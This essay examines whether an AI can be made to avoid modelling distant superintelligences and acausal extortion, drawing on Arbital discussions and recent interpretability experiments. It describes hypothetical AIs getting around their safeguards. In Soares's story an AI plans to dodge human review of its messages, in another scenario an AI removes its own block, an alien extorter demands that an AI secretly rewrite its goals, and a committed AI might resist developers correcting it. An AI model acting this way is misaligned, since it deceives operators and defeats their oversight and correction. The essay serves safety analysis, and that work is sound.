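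### Whether the worry is misplaced

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the idea of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning" in a comment that *distant SIs*, a copy of the Arbital page, preserves under his name. The fuller discussion on Arbital gives three reasons:

- The danger is real only if speculating about aliens is a much faster route to powerful AI than ordinary development, and in that case humanity has bigger problems.
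- An AI with that much computing power will already be thinking about how to think. What matters then is whether it can judge its own robustness, and developers have to solve that problem anyway.
- Warnings that sound crazy need more evidence than usual, because a few bad ones will make researchers dismiss the good ones.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant an AI that is intelligent enough to be extremely dangerous, but whose designers have limited its preferences so that it uses only a fraction of its abilities. If such an AI simulates a smaller but hostile mind that has no such limits, the limits no longer protect anyone. He agreed that this would not be high on his list of things to explain to sceptics.

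The reply answers the first objection better than the second. An AI that can tell which thoughts it can safely handle doesn't need a special rule about aliens, and an AI that can't will probably run into other dangerous thoughts too. Still, a rule could be a useful precaution while nobody knows how good the AI's judgement is.

A commenter on Arbital raises a different doubt, arguing that if humans can imagine these scenarios, it seems "pretty futile" to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them. Three arguments make that doubt more precise.

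### Entangled topics

Thinking about one thing often means thinking about another. One may cause the other or be part of it, or the two may serve the same purpose or work in similar ways. Similarity is the hardest of these connections to break. An AI that learns to predict how companies, generals or rival AIs pursue their goals is also learning how to predict an alien superintelligence, even if it never thinks about one.

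Developers also have to specify what the AI should avoid. Like a model trained to withhold events after a cutoff date, an AI that blocks thoughts about distant superintelligences would probably need the concept of a distant superintelligence to recognise those thoughts.

Today's chatbots provide a small example of avoidance spreading to nearby topics. Developers train them not to claim that they are conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, compared three small chat models with versions from which they had removed the refusal direction. They asked each version to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10.

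| | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 (no significant change) | – |

Training meant to stop models from making claims about themselves seems to have also affected what they say about animals. The ordinary models also scored lower on belief in the supernatural than those with the refusal direction removed. Removing that direction is only an indirect test of what safety training did, since it could change the answers for other reasons. But the researchers also compared one model with its base version and found that, after training, its internal direction for attributing minds pointed further away from its direction for safe answers.

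Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the *skill* of reasoning about minds. Accuracy on two tests of working out what people believe about one another's beliefs changed by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points, and neither change was significant. An earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), reached the same conclusion. Developers can apparently change what a model says about minds without making it worse at predicting people, which is good for an exclusion, but the model also keeps the skill it would need to model an alien.

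Researchers could test entanglement more directly with image recognition. They would train one network to recognise images, and penalise it whenever a second network could use the first's internal activity to distinguish, for example, wolves from dogs. If that distinction is separable from the rest of what the network learns, the network should still recognise every other animal very well. The researchers would then drop the penalty and measure how much training the network needs to learn the distinction. If the distinction is entangled with everything else the network has learned, a little training should be enough. The relearning tests on language models resemble this last step, and most standard unlearning methods did badly on them.

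The best reply to the entanglement argument is that aliens are an unusually easy case. This point appears in an Arbital page on AIs that can't model minds freely: there are no visible aliens, so excluding them shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world. Distant superintelligences don't affect everyday facts the way a basement affects a house's electricity bill. The reply is strong for causal connections, with the lack of detected alien signals as the main exception, but it doesn't address connections based on similarity.

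### Allowing only approved models of minds

A developer could instead list the minds that an AI *may* model, so that nobody has to describe the forbidden ones. The same Arbital page calls such a system a "behaviorist genie". It would understand material objects and technology very well, but it could model minds only in a few approved ways.

One version of such a system would detect when a problem is becoming one about a mind, and switch to an approved model. Another would use only algorithms that its developers understand and would not improve itself. Humans would have to approve each new subject before this system could think about it, and they would never approve distant superintelligences.

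The human checking could take a lot of work. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that tries to open a new subject involving human minds every second. If each request took a minute to check, the 86,400 requests a day would require 180 people working eight hours a day.

The loss of ability is probably a bigger obstacle. An AI that can't model its programmers in any detail will have trouble working out what they want. Christiano commented on the page that the idea was so unlikely to become relevant that it could wait until people ran out of urgent problems. The idea now looks even less likely to become relevant, because current models learn from human writing and much of their value comes from understanding people.

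A milder commitment could allow the AI to model only humans and existing AIs in detail. This would limit the AI much less, but it would keep its general skill at modelling agents and could still approximate a forbidden mind by combining parts of the models it is allowed to build.

### General skills that go around a block

An AI could reach a forbidden conclusion without having any single thought that its training had taught it to avoid. Nate Soares argues this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) through a story about an AI trained not to deceive its operators. Its training gave it internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deception. The AI is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell and sends experiments to a human-run laboratory.

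1. The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and looks for anything that could go wrong. Extrapolating from past delays, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that such a long message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
2. The delays really come from operators, who read long messages and sometimes discard them. The AI can't think about this, because thoughts about human review lead towards deception. It can still think about an unexplained obstacle.
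3. It finds that delays depend on how long and how novel a message is, and on the style of the operators' questions that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, and they stall.
4. A monitoring process notices the stall and tries a general technique, which is to translate the problem into an abstract graph. The operators become points in the graph, and their tendency to check messages carefully becomes a set of numbers.
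5. A search through the graph finds a solution that depends on when the operators check least carefully. The block doesn't react, because it has never had to recognise deception in a graph.

The AI has now planned to avoid human review without thinking about deceiving anyone. Its developers could extend the block to graphs, but that might damage its ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares argues that this is the general problem. Training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts does little harm to its abilities, but training it not to combine useful skills in new ways would severely limit them. Early success with a block is therefore weak evidence that it will hold in a more capable system.

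Soares calls the story unlikely and doesn't expect real AIs to think this way. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who read a draft, asked why the AI would turn to graphs instead of something more mundane. Developers could foresee a mundane route more easily, but the AI could also find it more easily.

A better reply is that the AI in the story has a reason to deceive, because avoiding review helps it finish its task. Soares stresses that this is a fact about the world, which the AI can discover in many ways. Modelling a distant superintelligence, by contrast, doesn't help anyone design a microbe. If Yudkowsky is right that no known task requires a limited AI to model one, a search for good solutions should seldom lead the AI to do so. This makes the exclusion much easier to maintain than a ban on deception, at least until the AI suspects that some distant agent could affect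 its goals.

Soares sees two solutions. One is to ensure that the AI never combines its skills in the forbidden way, which would require a deep understanding of how it thinks. The other is to make the forbidden thought useless, so the AI can think it freely but gains nothing from it. For extortion, that could mean an AI that never gives in to threats.

He adds in his footnotes that an AI may write another AI to do a task it finds too hard. Leaving the block out of the new system isn't a forbidden thought, so the block wouldn't prevent it. For the block to last, the AI must therefore also have the goal of building it into any system it writes.

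### When the system finds the block

In the second part of the story, the AI translates its graph solution back into ordinary terms and discovers that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start. A lack of information can't explain why its thoughts stalled, so it examines its own reasoning and notices that its thinking doesn't work normally on certain topics.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI slightly more intelligent than its makers reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. In the story, hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that it may be signalling from beyond Earth. The AI realises that it can't be sure who is communicating with it either. It then notices a strange gap whenever it tries to think about how distant superintelligences relate to its values.

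The AI's makers appear to have blocked it from modelling particular agents in order to protect it. But an alien superintelligence that had already taken control might install the same block and pose as the makers. The AI wants to serve the real humans, so it removes the block to make sure that it is serving them. Its loyalty therefore defeats the safeguard, and from then on its defences against manipulation develop without human control.

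The essay calls exclusions "generally metastable", meaning that they last only until something disturbs them enough. It recommends aligning the AI's own defences against manipulation instead, though its author has no idea how to do this. The author also admits to having only one scenario to go on, and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

One of those objections is that the AI in the scenario is already reasoning about what alien superintelligences want and how they might disguise themselves. An effective block would have prevented that reasoning, so the scenario shows only how an imperfect block might fail. But Soares's story suggests that imperfect blocks are more realistic. An AI can notice that something is missing from its thoughts without knowing what, and it may distrust the gap for reasons unrelated to aliens.

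Current evidence suggests that models can notice interference, but not reliably. In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told Claude models that someone might plant a "thought" in their internal activity, and then sometimes planted one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Both models are now more than a year old.

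A smaller model may hold more information than its answers reveal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters whose probability of answering "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3% when researchers planted a concept. Yet the researchers could recover up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept it was, roughly enough to narrow eight equally likely options to two or three.

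Models also occasionally correct for interference. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models' internal activity off topic while the models were answering questions. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B stopped, remarked that something was wrong and returned to the question while the interference continued. Switching off 26 internal features made such repeated attempts 25% less common. The researchers warn that a model can't distinguish a hostile manipulation from a beneficial one. If more capable systems repair their own reasoning in this way, they could also undo an exclusion.

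But these experiments *added* something to a model's activity, and an absence may be harder to notice. Another Claude experiment suggests that a model might not recognize a well-integrated change as foreign. Researchers forced the out-of-place word "bread" into an answer by Opus 4.1, which then called the word an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as its own. Trained avoidance is part of the same weights as everything else, so it may be closer to this case than to a separate component that the AI could find and delete.

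### A system that agrees with its own avoidance

An AI that knows about the exclusion and wants to keep it would have no mystery to investigate. Some people doubt that such a wish could survive in an AI that also badly wants to finish its tasks, but two competing goals can be stable. Suppose an AI divides its effort between its task, which gets a share a, and keeping to the rule, which gets a share b. If it tries to maximise

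log a + log b, where a + b = 1

then the best choice is to give half to each. It would never drop the rule, because the logarithm of b falls without limit as b approaches zero.

An AI committed to never modeling particular agents would use its intelligence to protect that exclusion. If it translated a problem into a graph, it would check what the points represented before acting on the answer. It might also reject any plan to look for permitted thoughts that do the same job as forbidden ones. It wouldn't search for a way around the rule, though it could still find one by accident.

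The hard part is training a system to want to avoid modelling particular agents. Penalties for forbidden thoughts may create only a reflex, which a more reflective AI would treat as an obstacle to its real goals. A ban on a large, vaguely bounded class of thoughts is also much harder to specify than a concrete goal such as designing a microbe. Penalties can also discourage the AI from checking its own behaviour, because if every thought close to the forbidden subject is unpleasant, so is asking whether a plan comes too close to it. None of this proves that training must fail, but nobody has a procedure that reliably works.

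Acausal extortion has one advantage here. There is a good reason to avoid thinking about it, because the threat depends on the victim modelling the extorter. An AI could understand this reason without thinking of a particular extorter. A rule such as "don't work out in detail what a threatening stranger wants from you" also avoids some of the difficulty of describing the forbidden subject, because it doesn't mention aliens.

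### How far the experiments carry over

Most experiments on topic avoidance concern facts, such as an invented author's birthplace, or behaviours, such as declining a request. Modelling an agent is a general skill that no particular set of documents contains, so there is nothing obvious to unlearn or filter out, and an AI that works with people would use the skill every day. A commitment not to use it on certain agents is more like refusing than forgetting, so the evidence on refusals is more relevant than the evidence on forgetting. However, a refusal only has to control what a model writes, while this commitment would also have to control what it computes internally.

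The pressure would also come from a different source. In the experiments, people reworded questions, split up requests or fine-tuned the model. A committed system might face no attacker at all, which would spare it some of the worst failures, but its own reasoning could gradually lead it to the forbidden subject, with no user's question to alert it. In the closest experiments, many models failed to refuse harmful requests that they had pieced together themselves, although more reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B a great deal. When GPT-4o had to ignore events after a certain date, reasoning step by step made it more likely to use them.

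The project's own later training could also weaken the avoidance. Training on as few as 1,600 ordinary examples badly weakened refusals in some chat models, and a system under development goes through far more training. Its developers would have to repeat the avoidance training at each stage or test afterwards whether the avoidance had lasted. If the system helps to train its successors, the developers would also depend on it to do the same for them.

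A system that wanted to keep its exclusion might do so far better than the tested models, few of which had any reason to keep theirs. Nothing those models cared about, if they cared about anything, depended on forgetting a fictional author. Deliberative alignment comes closest to providing a reason, since it teaches a model the policy behind its refusals, but a model can recall a policy without wanting to follow it. A system that did want to keep its exclusion might also resist developers who later decided that the rule was a mistake, which could make it harder to correct.

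### The reliability needed

Suppose a system carries out a million independent tasks, and its developers want a 99% chance that it never lapses. If p is the chance of a lapse in one task, they need:

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.99

This gives p ≈ 0.01 / 1,000,000, or about 1 in 100 million. With the best unlearning method in the repeated-sampling tests, 0.1% of single answers leaked a forgotten fact, a rate 100,000 times as high as p.

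That comparison is too harsh, because every question in those tests was about the forbidden subject. In ordinary work the subject would rarely come up, and

lapse rate per task = share of tasks that raise the subject × chance of a lapse when it comes up

If one task in 10,000 raises the subject, the system can lapse in one in 10,000 of those tasks and still meet the target. The best method would then lapse ten times too often, assuming that results on forgetting facts apply to topic avoidance at all.

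Developers would also have to demonstrate such a rate. If a system passes n independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its true lapse rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 tests without a lapse, all on tasks that raise the subject. For 1 in 100 million, they would need 300 million. The tests would also have to resemble the cases that arise in practice, and in Soares's story the block fails on a route that nobody thought to test.

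As with reworded questions, the tasks aren't independent. If a line of reasoning leads one copy of a model to break the exclusion, it will probably do so in every copy that follows the same reasoning, so lapses would tend to come in large numbers.

Monitoring would relax the requirement. If an alarm stopped 99 of 100 lapses before they did harm, the system could lapse in one task in a million and still meet the target. Arbital mentions the hope of safeguards that sound an alarm when an AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences imagining how to hack it. An alarm that monitors only the reasoning trace could miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

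### Whether one lapse would matter

In all these figures, any thought about a distant superintelligence counts as a failure, but successful extortion seems to require much more than such a thought. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an essay for people anxious about the idea, quotes a 2014 argument by Yudkowsky that an extorter does best if the victim believes the threat and the extorter never uses resources to carry it out. The victim should therefore doubt the threat unless it knows the extorter well enough to predict that the extorter would follow through.

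Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to expose themselves to such blackmail even if they tried. The essay adds that making a specific deal with an AI by simulating it would take an enormous mind, and that vaguely imagining an AI doesn't count. By this standard, an AI could consider aliens as an explanation for the lack of signals from space and then drop the subject without being in danger.

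That reassurance is about humans, though, and a commenter on the essay expects it to stop applying once advanced AI exists, because two AIs could know far more about each other than a human could know about either. Detailed simulation may also be unnecessary. The essay quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents could reach agreements more efficiently through short proofs about each other. If he is right, fairly brief reasoning could be enough. However, Critch is mainly interested in trade and shared norms, and he expects an agent to deal with a society of others rather than a single extorter.

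Blackmail also works only if the victim is willing to comply. An AI with a firm policy of ignoring threats could model an extorter in detail and still give it nothing. But for an AI that might comply, one lapse could have permanent effects. In Arbital's example of blackmail, the extorter demands that the AI rewrite its goals at once and conceal the change. Requiring human approval for any change to the AI's goals would give its developers a chance to catch this, if the AI couldn't bypass the requirement.

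The other hazards depend on duration in different ways. A passing thought can't contain a hostile mind detailed enough to escape, or a civilisation of conscious beings, but a false belief about living in a simulation could outlast the thought that produced it. One commenter on Arbital distinguishes a mild form of this problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few errors and humans correct them, so the damage is limited as long as a few errors can't be catastrophic. Even that condition is hard to meet, because the errors could affect all of the AI's predictions at once.

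In the severe form, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. The commenter calls this a failure to learn, because after a hundred wrong predictions the AI should conclude that it isn't in a simulation. A reply points out that a superintelligence might really run a million copies of the AI. The belief would then be true for almost all of them, so a process that corrects only false beliefs would leave it in place. An exclusion meant to cover this hazard would have to both end the forbidden line of thought and make the AI discard whatever it had concluded along the way.
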